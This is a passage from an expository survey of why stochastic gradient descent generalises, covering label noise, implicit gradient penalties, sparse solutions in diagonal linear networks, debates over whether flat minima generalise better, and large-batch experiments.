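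In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved the same failure for a related model with many parameters. They note that any noise can push parameters out of sharp minima, but noise whose strength depends on the parameters, such as label noise, also draws them towards places where it is weaker. Constant noise lacks this second effect. A similar pull towards places where the noise vanishes causes stochastic collapse.

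HaoChen and colleagues trained a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-100 with large batches. Adding Gaussian noise reduced the error by about 2 percentage points, while adding label noise reduced it by about 15 and recovered the performance of small-batch training.

### When the noise fades with the error

These results do not automatically carry over to ordinary SGD, because sampling noise disappears at an exact fit and the drift then stops. HaoChen et al. and Damian et al. both point out that ordinary SGD stays where it is if it starts at a solution that fits the training data exactly but generalises poorly.

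Sampling noise acts like label noise only if the model cannot fit all the data. Blanc and colleagues note that training with label errors of +δ and −δ is equivalent to running ordinary SGD on a dataset with two copies of each example, one with δ added to its label and the other with δ subtracted. No model can fit both copies, so the noise persists. In the ab model, targets scattered around 1 have the same effect.

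If the model can fit the data exactly, sampling noise can influence which solution it reaches only while errors remain. The size of this influence depends on how large the errors are and how long they last. In the ab model, a run from (2, 0.1) with η = 0.1 and a constant target of 1 loses only about 1% of its imbalance before r reaches zero.

Ordinary SGD may also not reduce any fixed quantity. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which SGD cycles forever. For deep linear networks, Corlouer and colleagues derived that each component ends at the same strength under SGD as under noiseless descent, unless there is label noise. But their derivation assumes that the layers are already balanced, so there is no imbalance for the noise to remove.

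### Sparse solutions in diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network consists of many copies of the ab model side by side. Its output is

Σⱼ aⱼbⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ are the input features. The network computes an ordinary weighted sum with coefficients βⱼ = aⱼbⱼ, but writing each coefficient as a product changes which exact fit training reaches. A solution is sparse if most of its coefficients are zero.

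Suppose every aⱼ starts at a₀ and every bⱼ at zero, and noiseless training proceeds in very small steps. For one example with features 1 and 0.5 and target 1, any coefficients with β₁ + 0.5β₂ = 1 fit exactly. The starting scale a₀ determines the choice:

| Starting scale a₀ | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

With small starting weights, each coefficient grows exponentially, and the coefficient of the larger feature fits the target while the other is still close to zero. As the starting weight size a₀ shrinks, the solution approaches the fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which tends to be sparse. With large starting weights, the solution approaches the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, (0.8, 0.4), which uses both features.

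Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved that ordinary sampling noise acts like a smaller starting scale. The calculation for the ab model suggests why. Each single-example step with error r multiplies the imbalance aⱼ² − bⱼ² by 1 − η²r²xⱼ². The imbalance starts at a₀² and would stay there under noiseless training in very small steps, so reducing it is equivalent to starting with a smaller a₀. Over a whole run with a batch size of one, the effective starting scale is about

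a₀ · exp(−η² sⱼ Σₜ Lₜ)

where sⱼ is the average of xⱼ² over the examples and Lₜ is the training loss at step t. The slower the loss falls, the larger the sum and the sparser the solution.

Pesme and colleagues tested this on 40 examples with 100 features, of which only five affected the target. SGD found a solution with lower test loss than full-batch descent did. They then calculated the effective starting scale from the SGD run and started full-batch descent at that scale. It reached approximately the same solution as SGD, which is strong evidence for the formula.

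The benefit in these experiments comes from learning rates well above those the theorem covers. With five true coefficients of 1 and a₀ = 0.2, the theorem's explicit limit on η for a 95% guarantee is about 0.000003. At that rate, the noise would reduce the starting scale by only about a thousandth of a percent. Pesme and colleagues used the highest learning rate at which training converged.

*High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) assumes a large number of features instead of a vanishing learning rate. For single-pass training on Gaussian inputs, it derives equations that predict the loss and the trace of the Hessian throughout a run. In the paper's simulations, large steps made the loss jump while the trace fell sharply.

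#### Label noise and the number of examples

With constant label noise, the sum in the exponent keeps growing, so the initial weights eventually stop mattering. The drift towards a smaller trace explains where the run ends. For a fixed product aⱼbⱼ = βⱼ, the minimum of aⱼ² + bⱼ² is 2|βⱼ|. If all features have the same variance, the flattest exact fit is therefore the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients.

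Li and colleagues used this to prove a large advantage over full-batch descent from large starting weights. If κ of d coefficients are non-zero, descent with label noise recovers them from a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, while full-batch descent needs a number proportional to d. With 10,000 features and 1,000 examples, the test loss of full-batch descent is at least 90% of that of a model that always predicts zero.

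HaoChen and colleagues had earlier proved recovery from about κ² examples, but with very strong label noise. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the size of the noise must be at least d² times the square of the starting weights. For 100 features and starting weights of 1, that is 10,000, although the true coefficients are all 0 or 1.

Both proofs assume that the features have equal variance. In the example with features 1 and 0.5, the trace weights each coefficient by the square of its feature. The smallest trace is 2 for the fit (1, 0) and 1 for the fit (0, 2), so label noise favours the second fit, even though its coefficients have the larger sum. The flattest fit is sparse in both cases, but it may use the wrong feature.

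### Large steps in deep networks

Sampling noise shrinks only if the loss falls. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, argue that a large learning rate makes SGD bounce between the sides of a valley, so the loss stops falling and the noise persists. They show that an SGD step is the same as a full-batch step with randomly altered labels, where the variance of the alterations is proportional to the loss. If the loss levels off, ordinary SGD should therefore behave like training with constant label noise.

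They prove that such bouncing persists in a one-parameter model with output xθ² and target x. The result holds for learning rates between 1/x² for the smallest input and 1.25/x² for the largest, so it applies only when all the inputs are within about 12% of one another.

Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that in deep networks, the noise shrinks the gradients of the network's outputs wherever they are not needed to fit the data. In a ReLU network, a hidden unit that is active on fewer training examples contributes less to these gradients, so the noise should favour features that respond to only a few inputs.

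Their experiments are consistent with this. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, test error ranged from 12% to 35% depending on the learning rate and when they lowered it. Runs that spent longer at a high learning rate learned sparser features and generalised better, although the training loss did not improve in that phase. As in the experiments on stochastic collapse, a long phase at a high rate may help in several ways, so these runs do not show that sparsity caused the improvement.

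Large steps may not have the same effect without noise. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues cite a proof that, in sparse regression with diagonal linear networks, large steps improve SGD but harm full-batch descent. A likely reason is that large steps shrink the effective starting scale unevenly across features. In the first step of a regression with 40 examples and five true coefficients of 1, full-batch descent shrinks the imbalance about nine times as much for the five useful features as for the rest, which holds back the coefficients that should grow. With single examples, the ratio is only 1.4.

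### Weak signals

Label noise can also help by preventing an exact fit. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, studied images with two patches. One contains a weak signal that is the same in every image except for its sign, which reveals the class. The other contains strong random noise that differs in each image. A network can classify the training images by learning the signal or by memorising the noise patches.

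One experiment compared full-batch gradient descent on the true labels with full-batch gradient descent that flips a small random share of the labels at every step. Both methods trained only the first layer of a two-layer convolutional network.

| Method | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | As small as one likes | At least 24% |
| Random flips | Stays well above zero | At most 2 exp(−Cd/n²) |

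Here d is the size of a patch, n is the number of images and C is a constant. The second bound is useful only when d is much larger than n².

With true labels, the network memorises the noise patches, so the loss falls and the gradient fades before it has learned the signal. Flipping an image's label reverses the update for that image's noise patch, which limits memorisation. The update for the signal is averaged over all the images, most of which have the right label, so the network keeps learning the signal.

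Huang and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 images with noise added to their fine detail. Label flipping improved test accuracy, and the improvement grew with the strength of the added noise. The theorem assumes that signal and noise are cleanly separated and that training runs for a suitable number of steps. Under these conditions, label flipping takes longer to reach low test error than ordinary gradient descent takes to fit the training data.

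### A penalty on batch gradients

Another line of work starts from the size of the steps and treats training as continuous descent on a slightly different loss. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived this loss for full-batch descent:

L(θ) + (η/4) |∇L(θ)|²

Over a time η, continuous descent on L moves the parameters by about −η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L, because the gradient changes along the way. An actual step moves them by −η∇L. To match it, the continuous motion needs an extra velocity of −(η/2)H∇L, which is the negative gradient of the added penalty.

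The penalty therefore describes the difference between discrete and continuous descent. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that a comparison with the ordinary step −η∇L would show no penalty. According to *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023), the remaining error after one step is of order η³. For a quadratic loss with curvature λ, the following table compares the factors by which one step multiplies the distance from the minimum.

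| ηλ | Continuous descent on L | Continuous descent with the penalty | Actual step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.535 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.150 | 0.025 | −0.900 |

The approximation is excellent for small steps but cannot overshoot, so it misses the oscillations that appear near the stability limit.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the method to SGD without replacement. Let m = N/B be the number of batches in an epoch and Lₖ the loss on batch k. Averaged over all orders of the batches, the parameters after one epoch lie close to the path of continuous descent on

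L(θ) + (η/4m) Σₖ |∇Lₖ(θ)|²

The penalty arises because each batch changes the gradient on later batches. Every order of the batches has a reverse, so on average each batch influences every other batch equally. But each batch appears only once per epoch, so it doesn't influence itself, and these missing terms produce the penalty on squared batch gradients.

The average squared batch gradient equals the squared full gradient plus the variance of the batch gradient. When B is much smaller than N, the penalty is therefore about

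(η/4) |∇L|² + (η/4B) tr Σ

where tr Σ is the total variance of the single-example gradients. The second part favours places where the noise is weak, with a strength set by the noise scale η/B. With label noise, Σ is σ²H at an exact fit, and this part becomes (ησ²/4B) times the trace of H, the same term that drives the drift along the valley.

Without label noise, the penalty is zero at every exact fit, so it can only alter the path to one. In the ab model with a single example, continuous descent on the penalised loss shrinks the imbalance by a fraction of about η²r² in the time of one step, which agrees with the exact factor 1 − η²r².

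The derivation for SGD requires ηN/B to be small enough that terms of third order in ηN/B are negligible. With 50,000 examples, batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, ηN/B is 39. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. The result also describes only the average over batch orders after one epoch, and individual runs differ by amounts of the same order in η as the penalty's effect.

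The penalty can be useful even where the proof does not apply. Smith and colleagues added it to the training loss and found that it raised test accuracy at small learning rates, and Geiping and colleagues used it to replace gradient noise in full-batch training.

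## Whether flatter minima generalise better

Large learning rates, variation between batches and label noise can all move training towards flatter minima. This improves generalisation only if flatter minima have lower test error. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, distinguish a strong and a weak version of the claim that flatter minima generalise better. In the strong version, ranking trained models by sharpness also ranks them by test error. In the weak version, the flattest models generalise well, but some sharp models may too.

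### Fewer digits for the weights

A small calculation illustrates Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description-length argument. Suppose rounding a weight may raise the loss by at most 0.005. A rounding error of v along a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by λv²/2, so the largest acceptable error is 0.1 at curvature 1 and 0.01 at curvature 100. Each weight therefore needs one more decimal digit at the sharper minimum. Few models have short descriptions, so one that does is unlikely to fit a large training set by luck.

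*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wanted a minimum to be equally flat for each parameter, as well as flat overall. If every weight is specified to the same number of digits, the sharpest direction determines how many digits they all need.

### A shifted loss surface

*ZENITH* (2026), a paper on automated optimisation, writes out the argument from a sideways shift Δθ between the training and test loss. The slope is zero at the training minimum, so only the curvature matters, and the test loss there exceeds the training loss by at most

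½ λ_max |Δθ|²

where λ_max is the sharpness. For a fixed shift, this limit is proportional to the sharpness.

But the shift usually depends on the curvature. In the four-target example, the training minimum is at θ = 3 and the curvature is 1. If the average of all possible targets is 3.5, the shift is 0.5 and raises the loss by ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.125. If we write θ as 10φ and train φ instead, the model makes the same predictions. The curvature rises to 100, but the shift falls to 0.05, so the loss still rises by 0.125.

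More generally, suppose the training and test gradients differ by g at the training minimum. If both losses have curvature λ, their minima are g/λ apart, and the test loss at the training minimum is g²/(2λ) above its lowest value. For a fixed g, this excess is larger when the minimum is flatter. Flatness therefore helps only if the gradient varies less between samples at flat minima, by enough to offset this effect.

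### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds limit the test loss without assuming a particular shift. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They apply to a network with randomly perturbed weights, and a simple version works as follows:

1. Before looking at the data, choose a distribution P over the weights, such as Gaussian noise of standard deviation s around the initial weights.
2. After training, add Gaussian noise with the same s to the trained weights. Call the resulting distribution Q.
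3. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

test loss under Q ≤ training loss under Q + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)]

Both losses are averages over the perturbation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from P. Here it equals R²/(2s²), where R is the distance between the initial and trained weights.

A larger perturbation reduces KL because it hides the exact values of the trained weights, but it also raises the training loss by about s²/2 times the trace of the Hessian. A flat minimum has a small trace, so it allows a larger perturbation for the same rise in loss. For example, with 50,000 examples, R = 10 and a training loss of zero, if the trace is 10, the best s is about 0.13 and the test loss is at most 0.26. If the trace is 1,000, the best s is about 0.03 and the bound is 1.2, which is useless because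 the loss cannot exceed 1.

Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, perturbs the weights only in the proof, so SGD itself runs unchanged. The proof bounds how much information the perturbed weights contain about the training set, then adds a penalty for how much the perturbation changes the final network's loss. This penalty is again smaller at a flat minimum.

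These bounds are evidence that flatter minima generalise better, but they are only upper limits, and they depend on other quantities such as R. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that a quantity can appear in a valid bound and still predict generalisation poorly. The VC dimension, an older measure of a model's capacity, typically correlates with generalisation in the opposite direction from the one its bound suggests. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) adds that rescaling the weights can change flatness-based bounds even if the network's outputs stay the same.

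### Early evidence from small image models

In 2019 Jiang and co-authors tested candidate predictors of generalisation on a large set of networks trained with many different settings on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, sharpness correlated strongly with generalisation, and worst-case measures, which are based on the most harmful small change to the weights, mostly did better than averages over random changes.

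Dziugaite and co-authors objected in 2020 that this method of comparison can hide failures, because a predictor may do well on average over many settings and still fail badly in some of them. They proposed judging a predictor by how reliably it works across settings. The networks were also convolutional models without the skip connections that most later designs use, so it is unclear whether the correlation extends to other architectures.

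### The same function at different sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection. Doubling the input to a ReLU unit doubles its output, so one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's predictions.

A network with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the effect. It outputs b · max(0, ax) for input x and is trained on one example, with input 1 and target 1. For positive a, the loss is (ab − 1)²/2, as in the earlier ab model.

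| Weights (a, b) | Output for input 3 | Output for input −3 | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | 3 | 0 | 100 |
| (100, 0.01) | 3 | 0 | 10,000 |

All three settings give the same output for every input, so they have the same test error. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer can be made as sharp as one likes in this way, provided its Hessian is not zero. Measuring flatness by volume does not distinguish these minima either, because the connected low-loss region around every such minimum with non-zero weights in both layers has infinite volume.

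One explanation is that the problem arises in the step from description length to flatness. Changing the parameters' units changes the curvature but not the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the PAC-Bayes bound, rescaling the distributions P and Q along with the weights would leave the result unchanged. The bound favours flat minima only because the perturbation to the weights has the same size in every direction.

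This refutes the idea that a network must be at a flat minimum to generalise, but it does not show that flat minima can generalise badly, or that training reaches the artificially sharp versions. With a learning rate of 0.1, for instance, the stability limit on sharpness is 20, so gradient descent could not settle at (10, 0.1). Flatness could still predict test error among the minima that training reaches.

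### Measures that rescaling does not change

One reply is to use adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and co-authors introduced in 2021. It measures the largest rise in loss when each weight can change by up to a fixed percentage. In the two-weight network, raising both weights by 10% always changes the output for input 1 from 1 to 1.21 and raises the loss by 0.022. Adding 0.1 to both weights raises the loss by 0.022 at (1, 1) but by 0.52 at (10, 0.1).

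Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error in larger and more recent models. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper of two models always has the higher test error, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is reversed. They also computed a version of sharpness that normalises the classifier's outputs, because otherwise, once a classifier has fitted the data, larger output weights make it look flatter.

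- They compared 56 vision transformers (image models built on the transformer architecture) trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation was close to zero or negative. Without normalisation, the flattest models tended to have the highest test error.
- For 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, sharpness did not identify the ones with the lowest ImageNet error after fine-tuning. On sketches and other unusual images, the flatter models consistently did worse.
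- For 50 fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. This included a test where the error ranged from 45% to 95%.

Some of the ImageNet models had not reached a training error near zero, so they may not have been close to a minimum. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), sharper models had higher test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on normalisation. For the transformers it was as low as −0.68.

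Sharpness was more closely related to the learning rate than to generalisation. Higher rates gave flatter models, which agrees with the stability limits. When training a ResNet from scratch, a high learning rate often improves test accuracy, so flatness and accuracy rise together. When fine-tuning CLIP, a high rate damages useful features that the model learned from a much larger dataset, so the flatter models do worse on unusual images. This may also explain some earlier positive results, because many of those studies varied the learning rate, batch size or other settings that change the noise.

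#### The right measure depends on the data

Diagonal linear networks show why a universal measure of sharpness may not exist. With suitably rescaled perturbations and equal-variance, uncorrelated features, the average-case sharpness of a solution that fits the data exactly is the sum of its absolute coefficients, and its worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. A solution with coefficients (1, 0) is therefore flatter than one with coefficients (0.6, 0.6) on the average-case measure (1 against 1.2), but sharper on the worst-case measure (1 against 0.6).

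The sum is the better guide if only a few features matter, but the maximum may be better if they all matter about equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a sparse problem and found a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the sum and test loss. But choosing the sum required knowing in advance that the true solution was sparse.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure of sharpness based on an entropy of the Hessian. Rescaling the layers does not change this measure, and the paper reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation. The paper also notes that measures unaffected by rescaling can differ in how well they predict generalisation, so this property alone does not make a measure useful.

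### When the flattest solutions fail

Sharp networks that generalise well contradict only the strong version of the claim. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested the weak version by asking whether the flattest networks that fit the training data exactly all generalise.

Each input in their main task is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which SGD with label noise also reduces. Their experiments used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. With a batch size of one and small steps, SAM also favours exact fits with a small trace.

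| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest fits generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes, under a condition on the training set | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Adding a constant, called a bias, to a hidden unit's input allows a simple form of memorisation. The inputs are corners of a cube, and a unit with a suitable bias can output zero at every corner but one. A network with one such unit for each training example fits the data perfectly but outputs zero for every new input.

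The memorising network is also as flat as an exact fit can be. An active unit with output h and outgoing weight v adds h² + (d + 1)v² to the squared length of the output gradient. This contribution is at least 2√(d + 1) · |vh|. The products vh must add up to the label, +1 or −1, so with the loss defined as half the squared error, the trace is at least 2√(d + 1), or about 11 for d = 30. The memorising network can reach this minimum because only one unit is active for each example. A network with four units, one for each combination of the first two inputs, can reach it for the same reason. The two networks can therefore have the same trace, although only the four-unit network is right on every new input.

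Wen and colleagues proved that, for a network without biases, the flattest fits have an average squared error of at most about d/n on new data, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. Small changes to the architecture can therefore determine whether flatness guarantees generalisation. In the network with layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden units' outputs for each example, some of the flattest fits generalise and others do not. SAM still found fits that generalise, so something other than low sharpness must have led it to them.

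### Better networks at sharper minima

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compares networks trained with and without common methods for improving generalisation. Each comparison used the same ten sets of initial weights and the same data order. The table gives averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Sharpness is measured as relative flatness, which combines curvature with the size of the last layer's weights so that rescaling the layers does not affect it. Despite the name, higher values mean a sharper minimum.

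| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

In this comparison, the flattest network had the lowest test accuracy and the sharpest had the highest. Even SAM, a method designed to find flat minima, produced sharper networks than the baseline.

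The largest differences partly reflect how closely each network fits the original training images. Augmented networks train on altered images and fit the originals less closely, so their cross-entropy loss would have more curvature even if their minima were no narrower in any useful sense. SAM alone gives a cleaner comparison because its training accuracy matches the baseline's, although the training losses may still differ. It doubled sharpness and raised test accuracy by 7 percentage points.

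Sharper networks are not reliably better either. Weight decay increased sharpness without improving accuracy. When Mason-Williams and colleagues increased the distance SAM moves uphill to ten times its usual value, sharpness rose to 4,156 but test accuracy fell to 62.9%. At a twentieth of the usual distance, the network was flatter and slightly more accurate than the baseline. On TinyImageNet, a harder image collection, SAM improved accuracy without significantly increasing sharpness.

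Their explanation is that sharpness depends on the function the network has to learn. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points, one inside the other. Moving the rings closer together made the minima sharper, although every network still classified all the test points correctly. Assigning random labels also made the minima sharper, but generally lowered test accuracy. A tight boundary between the classes can thus come from the task itself or from memorised errors, and sharpness does not distinguish the two causes.

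Some experiments still suggest that flatness helps generalisation. Mason-Williams and colleagues cite a 2025 study of grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise. When the researchers prevented relative flatness from improving, the network had difficulty leaving the memorisation phase. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it concerns one unusual kind of training. Mason-Williams and colleagues do not settle how training method, learned function and sharpness are causally related.

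### Noise as a test of reliability

Noise could improve generalisation even if flatness does not. Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, propose that SGD avoids solutions that depend too much on the particular training sample. The statistical bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between samples by repeatedly resampling the available data. Batches resample the training set in a similar way. If their gradients differ greatly, a different training set would probably have led to a different solution.

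Lan and colleagues illustrate this with a two-parameter example. They created 30 functions that all have a minimum at (7, 7). Each function also has a second critical point at one of eight other positions. This second point is a minimum with probability 0.65 and a maximum otherwise. The test loss is the average of all 30 functions. A training set consists of 30 random draws from them, so some functions appear several times and others not at all.

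In one training set, the draws created a false minimum at (7, 1) that was deeper and broader than the one at (7, 7). SGD nevertheless settled at (7, 7), where all the functions have a minimum and their gradients agree. The gradients differ at (7, 1), so the noise there is stronger and can push SGD away. SGD had an average test loss of 5.33 over ten training sets and 100 starting points. Full-batch descent did worse, with or without added Gaussian noise that did not depend on the data.

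This shows that noise can favour the better solution even when it is narrower. The experiment does not show how often this happens in practice, because Lan and colleagues built the functions to agree at the right answer. In an overparameterised network, the effect ends once the network fits the data exactly.

#### From gradient variance to the generalisation gap

Lan and colleagues also derive an approximate formula:

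generalisation gap ≈ ½ tr(HV)

V measures how far the trained parameters move, on average, when one training example is replaced. Curvature still matters, but a sharp minimum can have a small generalisation gap if the parameters barely move. The bound on tr(HV) has two terms. One depends on the gradient variance along the whole training path, which the implicit penalty on batch gradients tends to reduce. The other depends on how unusual the replaced example's gradient is, which SGD does not control.

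The formula leaves out a term that contains the gradient on the new example after training on it. This term is small only if the model fits each example almost exactly. In a problem like the four-target one, with N targets and variance σ², the true gap is σ²/N but the formula gives σ²/N². The formula's bound also requires small learning rates and a solution that changes little when one example changes.

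Experiments that add the two terms to the loss as explicit penalties give some practical support. In sparse regression with diagonal linear networks, using both penalties gave a best test loss 14% lower than penalising gradient variance alone. A simplified version of the second penalty also reduced the test loss of a convolutional network on FashionMNIST, although strong penalties could do harm at high learning rates.

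In real networks, this account is hard to separate from one based on flatness, because gradient noise is usually strongest in the directions of high curvature. Huang and Deng write that SGD's tendency to reduce its own gradient variance typically leads it to flatter regions, but can lead it to sharper ones if label noise differs between directions.

### A proven advantage in convex problems

SGD can also generalise better than full-batch descent when the loss has no separate basins. *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) proves this for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one. The proof assumes that the slope of each example's loss is bounded and that the parameters stay inside a ball of radius 1.

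With n examples and a learning rate of about 1/√n, single-pass SGD comes within about 1/√n of the best possible test loss. For full-batch descent with learning rate η and T steps, there are problems where the excess test loss is at least of order

η√T + 1/(ηT)

until it reaches a constant. With the same learning rate and number of steps as SGD, the first term does not shrink as n grows. To come within ε of the best test loss on such problems, full-batch descent needs about 1/ε⁴ steps, compared with 1/ε² for SGD. For ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 steps instead of 100, ignoring constants.

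The proof constructs a problem with a very large number of parameters:

1. Each example switches every parameter on or off at random, with equal probability. A parameter affects the main part of an example's loss only if it is on.
2. With enough parameters, some are off in all n training examples. Moving them in the harmful direction costs almost nothing on the training set but raises the test loss.
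3. A small extra slope in each example's loss pushes parameters one way if they are off and more strongly the other way if they are on. In the full-batch gradient, these slopes add up so that only the parameters that are off in every example move in the first direction.
4. Another part of the loss then moves these parameters by η each, one after another. After T steps they are about η√T from where they should be.

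Full-batch descent fails here because it moves in directions where the training loss is nearly flat but the test loss is not, and this failure is unrelated to sharpness. Single-pass SGD avoids it because an early step cannot depend on later examples, so SGD cannot single out the parameters that will be off in all of them.

*Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (Amir, Carmon and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to every method that uses only full-batch gradients. Adding momentum, regularisation or data-independent noise does not remove the disadvantage in these problems, because the method still lacks access to gradients on individual examples.

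The search for a simple quantity that SGD minimises may also fail. *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) constructs a convex problem where a large set of solutions have the same training loss and the same value of a given penalty. SGD ends at an essentially arbitrary solution in this set and still generalises, although choosing arbitrarily from such a large set would not generally guarantee a low test loss. The results cover a broad class of penalties, including many based on the size of the weights.

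#### Why this does not settle the matter for networks

The separation is a worst-case result. It shows that full-batch descent fails on some convex problem, which does not establish that it fails on typical data or on neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The original construction also needs at least T · 2ⁿ⁺⁵ parameters for n examples and T steps, which is about 670 million when both are 20. Later constructions reduced this to a number proportional to n, so the number of parameters is no longer the main objection.

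More seriously, the guarantee for SGD holds only while every example is new. In *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) proved that, with the learning rate that is best for a single pass, the excess test loss after two passes can be as large as a constant, however many examples there are. From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess loss has the same form as for full-batch descent, η√T + 1/(ηT). SGD has by then seen the whole training set, so later steps can depend on all of it.

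Gradient noise is still present in the second pass, but the proven advantage is gone. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the benefit of fresh examples than for the benefit of noise. Most of the image networks in the experiments above trained for many epochs, so the single-pass guarantee does not apply to them.

*Why Does Multi-Epoch Training Help?* (2021) proves a better bound on test loss for several passes over the training data than for one, for smooth losses that need not be convex. It assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared length of the gradient is at least proportional to how far the loss is above its minimum. The convex construction that makes a second pass harmful relies on losses with kinks, and Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open whether a second pass can also do harm when the loss is smooth and convex.

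## Experiments that reduce or remove the noise

Researchers can test how gradient noise affects generalisation by reducing or removing it and measuring accuracy on new data. Such experiments can test three different claims. Noise is *necessary* if no method without it generalises as well. It is *helpful at fixed tuning* if removing it lowers accuracy when the rest of the training method stays the same. It is the *main cause* of generalisation if networks do badly on new data without it. Noise would be helpful but neither necessary nor the main cause if, for example, it added two points of accuracy to a network that would have done well anyway, and another technique could add the same two points.

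### Large batches and sharp minima

The 2016 experiments of Keskar and colleagues started the current debate. They trained six networks on images and speech, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of 10% of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They used Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each parameter, and trained until the loss stopped improving.

To measure sharpness, they let each weight w change by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1) and searched for the largest rise in loss. They expressed this rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss. The table gives averages over five random starts for four of the networks.

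| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so training with large batches fit the data well. Stopping early would not have helped, because test accuracy did not peak and then decline.

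In another experiment, they saved a network after each of 100 epochs of small-batch training and continued training each copy with large batches. Copies from the first few epochs still ended up sharp and no more accurate than networks trained with large batches throughout, so a brief period of noise at the start was not enough to prevent sharpness or improve accuracy.

Keskar and colleagues concluded that large batches generalise worse because they lead to sharp minima. But in their own experiments, data augmentation and two other remedies narrowed the accuracy gap between large and small batches while the minima remained fairly sharp, which suggests that sharp minima and poor generalisation do not always occur together.

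The comparison also changed more than the noise. On CIFAR-10, the larger batch meant about 20 times fewer steps per epoch, and the learning rate was not raised to compensate, so large batches might just need different settings.

### Longer training and better tuning

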